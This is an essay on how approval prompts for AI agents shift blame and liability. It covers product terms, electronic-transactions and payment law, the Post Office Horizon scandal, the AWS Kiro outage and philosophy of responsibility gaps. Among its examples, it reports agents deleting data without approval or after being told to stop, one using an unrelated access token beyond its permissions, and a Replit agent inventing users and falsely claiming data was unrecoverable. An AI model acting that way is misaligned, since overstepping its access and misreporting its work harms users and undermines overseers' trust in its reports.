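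Suppose the agent has chosen shoes in the wrong size. The user glances at the total, approves it and later asks for a refund. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes the same problem with Muse, Meta's personal agent, which also needs separate approval for each purchase: "the correct price for the wrong shoe size is a perfectly plausible total". The shop can show that it sent exactly the shoes in the order, and OpenAI can show that the user reviewed the order and passed the security check. But the record won't show whether the user noticed the size or whether the agent had ignored an instruction about it.

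Similarly, if an agent deletes a customer's data and the log shows an employee's name next to the command, the employer can use the log to justify disciplining the employee, no matter how many prompts the employee had already answered that day. A developer can rely on a much broader approval. One declined a security report because the user had accepted a trust dialog.

Nobody seems to have counted how often companies refuse refunds or discipline staff on these grounds, and ChatGPT Wallet only launched on 13 November 2026. It is easier to find out what contracts and the law allow companies to do with an approval than what companies usually do with one.

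### What the user actually approved

Disputes are often about what an earlier permission covered. In September 2026, a few days after Meta launched Muse, a user named Matt Robb let it handle something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise anyone was coming. Meta investigated, but according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorisation it already had.

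The answer could make a big difference to who takes the blame, though it would make little difference to Robb's safety, since a stranger was on the way to his home in either case. If Robb had once allowed Muse to message buyers and arrange sales, Meta could say that he had authorised the visit. Meta could probably find the permission, because Muse keeps an activity log of actions and permissions.

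Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, explains how a complete log can still mislead. Users ask for a task, such as building a database, but the system asks them to approve individual operations, such as running a command. The harm comes from the combined outcome of many operations, which nobody approved as a whole. A record might therefore show "forty-seven green lights" without showing the outcome they led to.

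Records can also protect users. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway and continued after she sent several commands to stop. A full log of that session would be good evidence for her because it would contain her instruction and no approval.

But it matters who keeps the log. In another of Huang's cases, a coding agent made by Replit deleted 1,206 records about executives from an investor's database and invented 4,000 fake users. It then falsely told the investor that the data could not be recovered. An agent's account of what happened is poor evidence, so a user needs records that the agent can't write or change. Those records are usually on the company's servers, much as Tesla held the crash data in the Benavides case.

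### What product terms make users responsible for

OpenAI's *Service terms*, as updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for the actions that Dots, its agents for personal tasks, take on their behalf. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes "reviewing actions and communications". They are also responsible for transactions, and must monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider. *Apps Used At Own Risk*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September.

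Under the contract, the user has these duties and is responsible for what a Dot does, whether or not it asked for approval first. An approval mainly makes the contract harder to dispute. A user who wasn't asked can argue that reasonable oversight would not have caught the action in time, but if the user approved it, OpenAI can reply that they had the chance to review the action and did so.

Users could dispute what "appropriate" means. If an agent sends dozens of prompts an hour, a user could argue that nobody can review them all properly, and the low catch rates in Anthropic's experiment would support this. OpenAI could answer that the user should have set tighter limits, which the terms also require.

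"Responsible" is ambiguous here too. ConductAtlas summarises the clause as making users "liable" for their agents' transactions, but OpenAI did not use that word. The clause most likely means that OpenAI does not intend to pay. It can't determine what a user owes a shop, or a stranger whose files the agent deleted, because neither agreed to OpenAI's terms.

### How much a user could recover

Even a user who proves that OpenAI was at fault may get very little. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude damages for lost data and limit the company's total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, and people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

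In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. If the user pays $20 a month for the agent, the cap would be $240.

Users also agree to settle disputes by individual arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account or go to small claims court. They give up class actions and jury trials, so a dispute would not normally reach a jury like the one in Miami, which put most of the fault on George McGee but still made Tesla pay. A business that uses the service under these terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else makes a claim over that use.

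Other developers have set similar limits. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or six months' payments, whichever was greater. Google's general terms, as revised in 2024, set the cap at $200 or 12 months' payments. When Google introduced an agent in its Gemini app in 2025, it said the agent would ask for confirmation before important steps such as making purchases and sending messages. Anthropic told people who used Claude in their browsers that they remained responsible for what it did on their behalf. In all three cases, the amount the company could owe depends mostly on the price of the subscription, although the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access.

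In its terms, OpenAI promises business customers that it will cover certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over its models' output, unless the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filtering or safety features. This clause is not about agents' actions, but a company could easily write a similar one for approval prompts. An employer might then lose its protection because an employee clicked past a warning.

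Many disputes probably never get as far as the terms. Nolan reported that Alexey Grigorev, who lost his website's database while using Claude Code, wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He may be right about his own part, but Elish suspected that people who believe they were at fault may never use their legal rights. Users who remember clicking yes have an especially clear reason to blame themselves.

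### Promises of control

Developers describe approvals more favorably in their product guides than in their terms. Mistral, a French AI company, tells users of its agent in *Safety and approvals* that "nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it". The agent stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* similarly presents consequential actions as under the user's control, and advises people to set explicit boundaries for purchases, deletions and other actions, including "accepting legal terms". An agent without that last boundary might agree to another company's liability cap on the user's behalf.

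After a harm, the company can use a promise like Mistral's to argue that the user must have approved anything important the agent did. But if the agent did something important without asking, the user can cite the same promise to argue that the product did not work as described.

British regulators seem ready to hold companies to such descriptions. When Muse launched in the UK on 24 November 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law there, said in a statement that ordinary consumer law applies to personal agents (CMA, 2026). Companies must therefore give people fair terms and clear information that does not mislead them. The CMA had started talking to Meta some weeks earlier, and said that Meta had then changed its terms "to make them fairer for consumers", as quoted in Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026).

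The CMA did not say which terms had changed, so it is unclear whether any concerned approvals. It also did not formally approve Muse. According to Radar Digital, however, the CMA expects contracts to match how a product works and what the company promises in its marketing. That could be awkward for a company that promises customers close control but leaves them to bear the losses when their approval doesn't give them that control.

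### Confirmation screens and the right to undo a mistake

American law gives confirmations a more direct effect in one situation, when a person makes a mistake while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a term broad enough to include an ordinary automated checkout. The rule is in Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form.

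Suppose a customer means to order one printer from a shop's website and types 11. They can cancel the effect of the mistake if the website gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also promptly tell the shop, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the printers, and not have used or benefited from them.

The customer loses this right if the website did provide an opportunity to correct the error. The official comments on the act give a confirmation screen as an example. Section 10 prohibits the shop from removing the right with a clause in its terms, but the shop can remove it by adding a page that says "You are ordering 11 printers" and a button to confirm. This rule is sensible because the page will prevent many mistakes, and the shop shouldn't have to pay for those the customer had a good chance to catch.

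The rule works less well if the page leaves out the detail that is wrong. A customer who sees only a total price is unlikely to notice a wrong shoe size. The customer could argue that the screen therefore does not count as an opportunity to correct that error, and the wording of section 10 supports this. A customer who scrolled past the size in small print would have a weaker argument.

Section 10 covers someone dealing with another party's agent, so it applies to fewer approval prompts than it might seem to. It applies fairly clearly if a shop's chatbot asks a customer to confirm an order. A Dot, however, acts for its user. If it orders 11 printers after the user asked for one, the user's own software made the error, not the user in dealing with the shop's system. Section 10 leaves that case to the general law of mistake and any contract between the parties.

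The user may find it hard to escape the purchase under those rules. Section 14 of the same act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions, so an order the user never saw may well be binding. An approval makes the shop's case even stronger.

### When a payment counts as authorised

Payment law also depends heavily on consent. Under American federal law, someone whose credit card is used without authority generally loses no more than $50. A use counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Debit card users have similar protection, but can lose much more if they are slow to report the problem. If a customer gives someone their debit card, that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer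 allowed to use it.

Legislators wrote these rules with thieves and relatives in mind, and it is not settled how they apply to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Approval by fingerprint largely avoids that question, because a user who has seen and confirmed the order has little basis for arguing that somebody else made the payment.

Authorised payments still have some protection. Cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not what the seller agreed to supply. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that Wallet preserves existing card protections for "eligible disputes", which would include a defective item. But in the case of Wagman's holiday, the user authorised the flights and the airline supplied them. The agent chose the wrong weekend, and existing dispute procedures do not clearly establish who should bear that loss.

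Under Wallet's current rules, the user would at least have seen the booking before paying, but that may change. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, after setting limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman welcomes this, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Users would then consent before the agent had found anything to buy.

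Payment companies are building records for both kinds of consent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are digital statements that the user signs with a cryptographic key so that any later change can be detected. When Google launched the protocol in 2025, it had two main types of mandate. A user who was present for the purchase signed a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. For purchases the agent would make later on its own, the user signed an intent mandate with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline.

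In a dispute over the wrong weekend, a signed cart with the flight dates in it would count strongly against the user. An intent mandate that named the right weekend would show that the agent had broken its instructions, but one with only a price limit would help the company, because the agent stayed within it. Wagman argues that mandates should therefore record what the user wants, including conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The signature on its own can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood it.

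British payment law is stricter about what a record can prove. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the bank to show that the payment was authenticated and properly recorded. Even then, the bank's record that someone used the card or app is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment. The rule does little for someone who admits pressing the button but says they misunderstood what they were approving.

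### The Post Office accounts

The UK's Post Office scandal is a much older case of a company holding people to something they had confirmed on a screen. Subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran local branches for the Post Office. From around 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu that sometimes showed false shortfalls.

At the end of each trading period, usually four or five weeks, a subpostmaster had to submit a statement of the branch's accounts before starting the next period. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster could pay in the difference or choose "settle centrally", which moved the amount to an account that the Post Office could later ask them to pay. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure. A subpostmaster who thought it was wrong had to phone a helpline, and could see very little of the data behind it.

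The Post Office then treated the statements as the subpostmasters' own accounts. It pursued people for the missing money and prosecuted some of them for false accounting because they had confirmed figures they knew did not match the cash in the branch. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others in 2021.

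The High Court ruled on the subpostmasters' contracts in March 2019, in the Common Issues judgment in *Bates v Post Office*. The Post Office argued that a subpostmaster was its agent, someone who legally acts for another, and that agents are bound by the accounts they submit unless they can prove an error. Mr Justice Fraser rejected this for shortfalls that subpostmasters had disputed. He held that someone who had told the helpline a figure was wrong had not agreed to it by submitting the statement, which was the only way the system let them continue. He also held that, under the older of the two main contracts, the Post Office had to show that a loss was real and that the subpostmaster's carelessness or error had caused it.

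The court looked beyond the confirmation on the screen to what the subpostmasters could actually have done. They often knew that something was wrong but had no way to refuse the figure. The same reasoning would help an employee whose software offers only "approve" and "approve later", but it would help a typical approver less. Davidov, for example, could have refused with one click, but he had no idea that anything was wrong until the photographs were gone.

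The judgment also came very late. Subpostmasters had been challenging Horizon's figures for well over a decade, and many had already lost their businesses or gone to prison. A court considered what their confirmations meant only after more than 500 of them brought a joint claim. OpenAI's terms would generally prevent its American users from bringing a similar class action.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

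In the Post Office cases somebody had at least confirmed something, but the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, shows that a user can be blamed without approving the harmful action. The *Financial Times* based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that account, the coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Such changes would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case.

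Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It said that the interruption affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quoted a shorter version, "user error, not AI error", which does not appear in the published statement. Amazon also called the *Financial Times*' report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", although it had earlier said that a second incident had not affected a customer-facing service.

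Amazon pointed to the engineer's permissions rather than saying that the engineer had approved the deletion, so the blame followed from how someone had set up access. It is unclear who the "user" in "user error" was, because an engineer who runs a tool with too many permissions may not be the person who granted them. Workplace agents often divide these roles. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, for example, explains that workspace-wide defaults can be in place before an individual account is connected.

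Amazon still used the approval prompt in its defence. The company told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control", partly because it asks for authorisation by default. On this view, the engineer's mistake was to work without a check that the product normally provides. A prompt can therefore be used against someone who never saw it, if they could have had it switched on.

Other people at the company had also shaped the situation. According to Engadget, managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week, and a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS afterwards added mandatory peer review and staff training, which are sensible precautions against one person's mistake, but it could have added them before December.

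In March 2026 Amazon had a separate dispute over its shopping site, which a different part of the company runs. After a series of outages there, the *Financial Times* reported that AI-written code was involved. Last Week in AWS dates Amazon's rebuttal to 11 March, three weeks after the one about Kiro. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that the cause was unrelated to AI. But this time it accepted that its own systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". This explanation is better than the one for Kiro because Amazon acknowledged its own failure to contain the mistake as well as the user's part in it.

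An internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting about the shopping site's outages initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Nolan. CNBC reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting. If Amazon is right that AI did not cause the outages, the deletion may have corrected an error. But an engineer who later wanted to argue that the tool had contributed to an outage would have lost useful evidence, while their approvals would still be in the log.

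## When an approver deserves blame

A log can prove that an engineer approved a deletion, but it can't settle whether the engineer deserves blame. Elish's work suggests an argument that such blame is often misplaced. She does not set it out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.
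2. An approver who oversees an agent in name only lacks the control, the knowledge or both.
3. So it is a mistake to blame that approver for the harm.

### Testing the argument

The first premise rests on the two usual conditions for blame, which Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) and *Owning Decisions* both accept. The words "should have known" matter because if only actual knowledge counted, approvers could escape all blame by never reading a prompt.

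It is harder to show that approvers lack control. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody would blame the technician if the vehicle fell into a hole. An approver has much more control, because the agent waits for an answer and one click can stop it.

But the power to stop one action may not be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. The person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter most. Davidov, for example, could refuse to let his Office files be deleted but had no say over the folder that the script deleted. People may also lack information or options, or be unable to respond properly in the circumstances. Someone who presses a button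 by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that approving by reflex is common. It doesn't show whether the testers who approved the dangerous command couldn't catch it or didn't try, and blame depends heavily on which it was. The claim that approvers lack control or knowledge is therefore true of some and false of others, so excusing a particular approver requires looking at the conditions that person worked in.

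### Blame for an earlier choice

The best reply to the argument is that, although the approver had little control when they clicked, they may deserve blame because of an earlier choice. Suppose a driver gets drunk and hits someone. The driver may have been too drunk to brake in time, but most people would still blame them, because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, since it traces the blame for a harm back to an earlier choice. An approver might similarly deserve blame for deciding to stop reading prompts, or for accepting a reviewing job they knew they could not do.

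Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to a military commander. A commander with enough knowledge and training who consciously deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, even though the commander could not have predicted that attack. They say the same of a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict well enough what it will do.

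Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works when the person chose freely, knew the risk and had a real alternative. A user who lets an agent run almost any command on a live system, just to save a few minutes, meets all three conditions if they understood what the setting did. They can't later complain that they never saw the command. Vasquez is a fairly good example too. Automation complacency may explain why her attention wandered from the road, but not why she had a television show playing when she knew that Uber banned phone use.

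Tracing fails if one of these conditions is missing:

- **A quota.** If an employer demands more approvals per hour than anyone can read, the only alternative to skimming may be losing the job. An engineer who has warned a manager about this has probably done as much as anyone could ask.
- **No power to refuse.** The subpostmasters chose to run their branches, but they did not know that Horizon would show false shortfalls and give them no button for disputing the figures.
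- **A prompt that leaves out the effect.** Even if Davidov had a habit of skimming prompts, it would not explain the loss of the photographs.

Blame is harder to assign when an approver's attention fades gradually. A drunk driver chose to drink, but few approvers decide to stop reading. Their attention slips over dozens of prompts, and there may be no single choice that led to the harm. An approver who knows this happens could take breaks or ask for fewer prompts, so some blame may be fair, though not much.

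Tracing also applies to companies, often more strongly. The manager who decides how many prompts one person must answer is usually under less pressure than the person answering them, and may know more about the risk. Uber, for example, knew that some of its operators used their phones at the wheel. Anyone who blames an approver for an earlier choice should also be willing to ask who made the choices before it.

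It is also unclear how much blame an earlier choice can justify. Thousands of users may skim their prompts equally carelessly, and only one of them loses a database. Philosophers disagree about whether such bad luck can make that user more blameworthy than the others, but tracing blame back to the earlier choice supports blaming the user for the careless habit more clearly than for the whole loss.

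### The choice to delegate

For some agents, the earlier choice may be the only one a person can make carefully. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining unimportant requests. She would lose most of the agent's benefit if she reviewed every action, but she would notice some harms too late if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards.

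Under one proposal, the approver sets rules, limits and values in advance and specifies when the agent must stop and ask her. She then inspects what it did and revises the rules. If something goes wrong, she has to answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

This reasoning fits someone who configures their own agent. It fits an employee much less well if an administrator chose the permissions and the employee only receives the prompts, because the administrator had the opportunity to take precautions. A rule that makes "the human in the loop" answer for everything would treat both cases the same way.

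### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the approver doesn't deserve blame, perhaps nobody does. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. Traditionally, he argues, people hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker when it does not. This arrangement fails when a machine learns while in use. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

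In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the system is meant for places without an expert, and nobody would need the machine if an expert had to come with it. With approval prompts, however, a company can keep a person who takes the responsibility but has neither the time nor the knowledge to verify anything.

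Matthias's argument gives approvers only a limited excuse. An approval prompt shows the action before it happens, so someone who reads "delete the live customer database" does not need to predict what the agent will do. The excuse is much stronger when the approver can see the command but cannot tell what effect it will have.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps, and that machines that do not learn can also cause them. The table applies each gap to approvals.

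| Gap | What goes wrong | Example with an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody can fairly be blamed for an avoidable harm | The approver, the employer and the developer each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their actions to one another | The approver cannot tell a customer why the agent proposed the deletion |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | An official approves an agent's refusal of a benefit, but only a contractor knows how the agent reached it |
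| Active responsibility | People are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it | The developer relies on the approver to catch mistakes, while the approver relies on the developer's safety checks |

On this view, excusing the approver is not enough. If everyone has an excuse, people have less reason to be careful, and victims may look for a scapegoat. The approver is an obvious candidate because their name is in the log, so a culpability gap can help create a moral crumple zone.

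Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss two less worried philosophers, Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse despite reasonable precautions, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. This is true of approvals, since there is no agreed standard for how long an engineer should spend on a prompt.

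In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as follows. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to some human, we can hold that human responsible, so there is no gap. If we can't, and we can't sensibly blame the machine, then it would not be right to blame anyone, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

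Matthias and Tigard both allow that a machine may cause harm for which no human deserves blame. They differ mainly over whether this leaves a gap in responsibility. Neither gives a reason to blame an approver just because there is no one else to blame. But Tigard also thinks that holding people to account has purposes other than punishing those who deserve it. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, he writes that we often want "to see that the future is better than the past". For that purpose, it can be worth questioning an approver who did nothing wrong.

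### Answering for a harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable. In his view, people must answer for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind.

His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They can ask him what happened and whether he took care. He may answer briefly that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

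Kiener also rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each slice gets smaller as more people share it. In one of his cases, an engineer's software occasionally speeds a car up in fog, and the owner has fitted tyres with poor grip on wet roads. Together these cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Both people have to answer for the crash, although one may have a stronger duty to do so. An employer therefore can't avoid questions about a deletion by pointing out that an employee approved it.

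One weakness of this account is that it depends on who has a duty to guard against the harm. A lorry driver clearly has such a duty. A user of an AI agent may have one mainly because a company wrote it into its terms, as OpenAI did when it required users to oversee their Dots. If a contract is enough to create the duty, a company can make its customers answerable for harms they have no realistic way to prevent. A more reasonable account would also require that the person had some real ability to guard against the harm.

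It is also unclear what an approver can be expected to explain. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't, and he can't see how it reaches its recommendations. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is neither blameworthy nor answerable for the discrimination, because he can't say why the system treated the applicant as it did.

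Kiener's account is more useful here because it requires less of Herbert. He can explain why he trusted the system and what he checked, and the people who built and accredited it can explain the rest. An approver can explain why they approved an action even if they can't explain why the agent proposed it.

### Meaningful human control

Organisations could design their systems so that someone is properly in control, instead of arguing about blame after an accident. Meaningful human control is a standard for doing this. It began as a principle for autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Both conditions apply to the whole system of people, software and rules, not just to the machine.

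Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Claude Cowork failed this test with Davidov's photographs. It mistakenly treated their folder as empty, so it would presumably have run the same command whether or not he wanted to keep them.

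Baum and colleagues also distinguish immediate reasons from more distant ones, such as long-term plans and values. An agent can respond perfectly to each click on "approve" or "refuse" and still fail to do what the user wanted overall. Approval prompts convey immediate reasons much better than distant ones.

The tracing condition is a requirement for designers, distinct from the argument about earlier choices that shares its name. For each important action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must know enough about what it can and can't do, be aware that others may hold them responsible, and be capable of doing what the role requires. Kozlovski stresses that an organisation can't meet this condition by arbitrarily naming a safety driver or an engineer as the responsible person. The person needs suitable training and a practical way to act. How much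 they must understand depends on the system, and the theory leaves this open by design.

An approver with sixty prompts and no training does not meet the tracing condition. But the system satisfies the condition if just one person in it does. That person might be an engineer at the developer who knows exactly how the agent tends to fail and has the authority to change it. This would be no reason to blame the approver.

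Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the theory to the Uber crash. In their view, the legal process treated Vasquez as the one in control because the car would have responded if she had intervened. They add that Uber chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and that Arizona allowed this in order to attract technology companies. Uber and Arizona therefore both seem to bear some of the blame and owe the public an explanation. This account of the crash is fuller, but it is little help in deciding how much blame each party deserves.

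### Hiding behind the machine

People can also make the opposite mistake and let someone off because a machine was involved. Philosophers call it agency laundering when people hand a decision to a machine and then use the machine to obscure their own responsibility. A manager does this if they have an agent choose which employees to dismiss, approve the list without reading it, and tell those employees that "the system decided". The manager lacks knowledge only because they preferred not to know, so tracing applies easily.

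The way people talk about agents can make this easier. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) complains of a "suspiciously convenient vocabulary" in which systems "decide" and agents "go rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word makes software sound human and obscures important issues. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

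Saying that a system acted on its own is not always misleading. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa writes that the agent "decided on its own" to fix the problem. That wording is useful because it makes clear that nobody had asked for the deletion. It becomes an excuse only if the account leaves out how the agent could reach such a powerful token.

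The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that this gets harder "when delegation becomes loss of control". Saying "the agent decided" doesn't make clear which of these happened. A person who delegates a task has made a choice and can be asked about it, while someone who has lost control of an agent may have a better excuse, but only if they took reasonable care beforehand.

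A company can avoid blame by pointing to the person who approved an action, just as it can by pointing to the agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% of a panel of AI experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, said that the phrase "autonomous decision maker" enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The article argues that naming one human owner for each agent may only move the blame to the nearest employee, who did not design the system and had little power to stop it. Naming an owner can still make sense, but only if the owner has the authority to change the agent's permissions or switch it off.

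*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* calls arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks", and argues that they result from design decisions, not from anything inherent in AI. It also says that civil servants traditionally give up much of their freedom to decide in exchange for little or no blame as long as they follow the rules. An approver in a moral crumple zone gives up that freedom too, but isn't protected from blame.

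### One deletion, three prompts

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up storage space. The agent proposes deleting a database, the engineer approves, and the deletion destroys a customer's live data, which has no usable backup. How much blame the engineer deserves depends largely on the approval prompt and the conditions in which it appeared.

In one version, the prompt includes the customer's name and a warning that the database is live and the deletion is permanent. The engineer knows the system, has plenty of time and can refuse without penalty, but approves the deletion anyway. This engineer had control and either knew what would happen or would have known after reading two lines, so they deserve substantial blame. The employer may deserve some too, for letting one click destroy a customer's data.

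In another version, the prompt is worded just as accurately, but it is the sixtieth of the day and looks like the other fifty-nine. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, most people would probably miss the problem. Sixty prompts over an eight-hour day is one every eight minutes, so the number alone is not an excuse. If the engineer let the prompts pile up and cleared them all just before going home, tracing the mistake back to that choice supports some blame. If the prompts arrived in a burst and the employer expected immediate answers, the engineer deserves little blame, and whoever set that pace deserves more.

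In the last version, the prompt describes the target as a temporary test database, but the command deletes the live one. An engineer who reads the prompt carefully and approves the command deserves no blame, unless something else should have made them suspicious, such as a listed size far too large for a test database. The developer deserves blame if it knew that its descriptions were sometimes wrong and did nothing. If reasonable testing would have missed the error, there may be nobody to blame.

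The engineer is answerable in all three versions, and so are the employer and the developer, but they have different questions to answer.

| Prompt | Engineer | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with time to read | Why did you approve it? | Why could one person delete live data that had no backup? | Why did the agent propose deleting live data to save space? |
| Sixtieth of the day | How closely were you reading, and had you told anyone you could not keep up? | Who decided how many prompts one person should answer? | Why did a dangerous action look like a routine one? |
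| Wrong description | What did the prompt tell you, and did anything seem odd? | Could staff check a description against the command? | How did the description come to differ from the command? |

The engineer who saw the wrong description can answer in a sentence or two, much like Kiener's lorry driver. The one who approved the sixtieth prompt is in a more awkward position, because admitting that they had stopped reading would tell the employer something it needs to know about its review process, but the employer could also use it to discipline them. Engineers are more likely to be honest about this if the employer decides beforehand not to hold it against them.

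## When a prompt moves the cost of harm instead of preventing it

Deciding who deserves blame means looking back at one deletion, whereas economists who study accident law ask who will take more care next time if a particular person has to pay. An approval prompt can save a developer money by preventing some of the harm, or through a liability transfer, in which the user pays for more of the harm that still happens.

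### The Hand formula

American courts often decide whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. The appeal judge Learned Hand (1947) set out this comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a dispute about a sunken barge. In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the ropes that held the *Anna C* to a pier in New York Harbor. Soon afterwards the barge broke loose with five others and hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the attendant responsible for it, had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

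Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a $500 precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The precaution costs less than the expected loss of $1,000, so leaving it out is negligent under Hand's test. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1998) that Hand did not make clear whether he meant the total cost of care or the cost of a little more care. They assume the second, so the test compares the cost of the extra precaution with how much it lowers the expected loss.

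The precaution in this case was a person, the bargee, and Hand considered which harms he could have prevented. Hand saw no reason to think that the men from the tug would have listened if the bargee had objected to the ropes. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand also accepted that nobody can be on watch all the time, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Both points apply to approvers, who are a precaution only against harm they could realistically catch and for whom constant attention is a burden.

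### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

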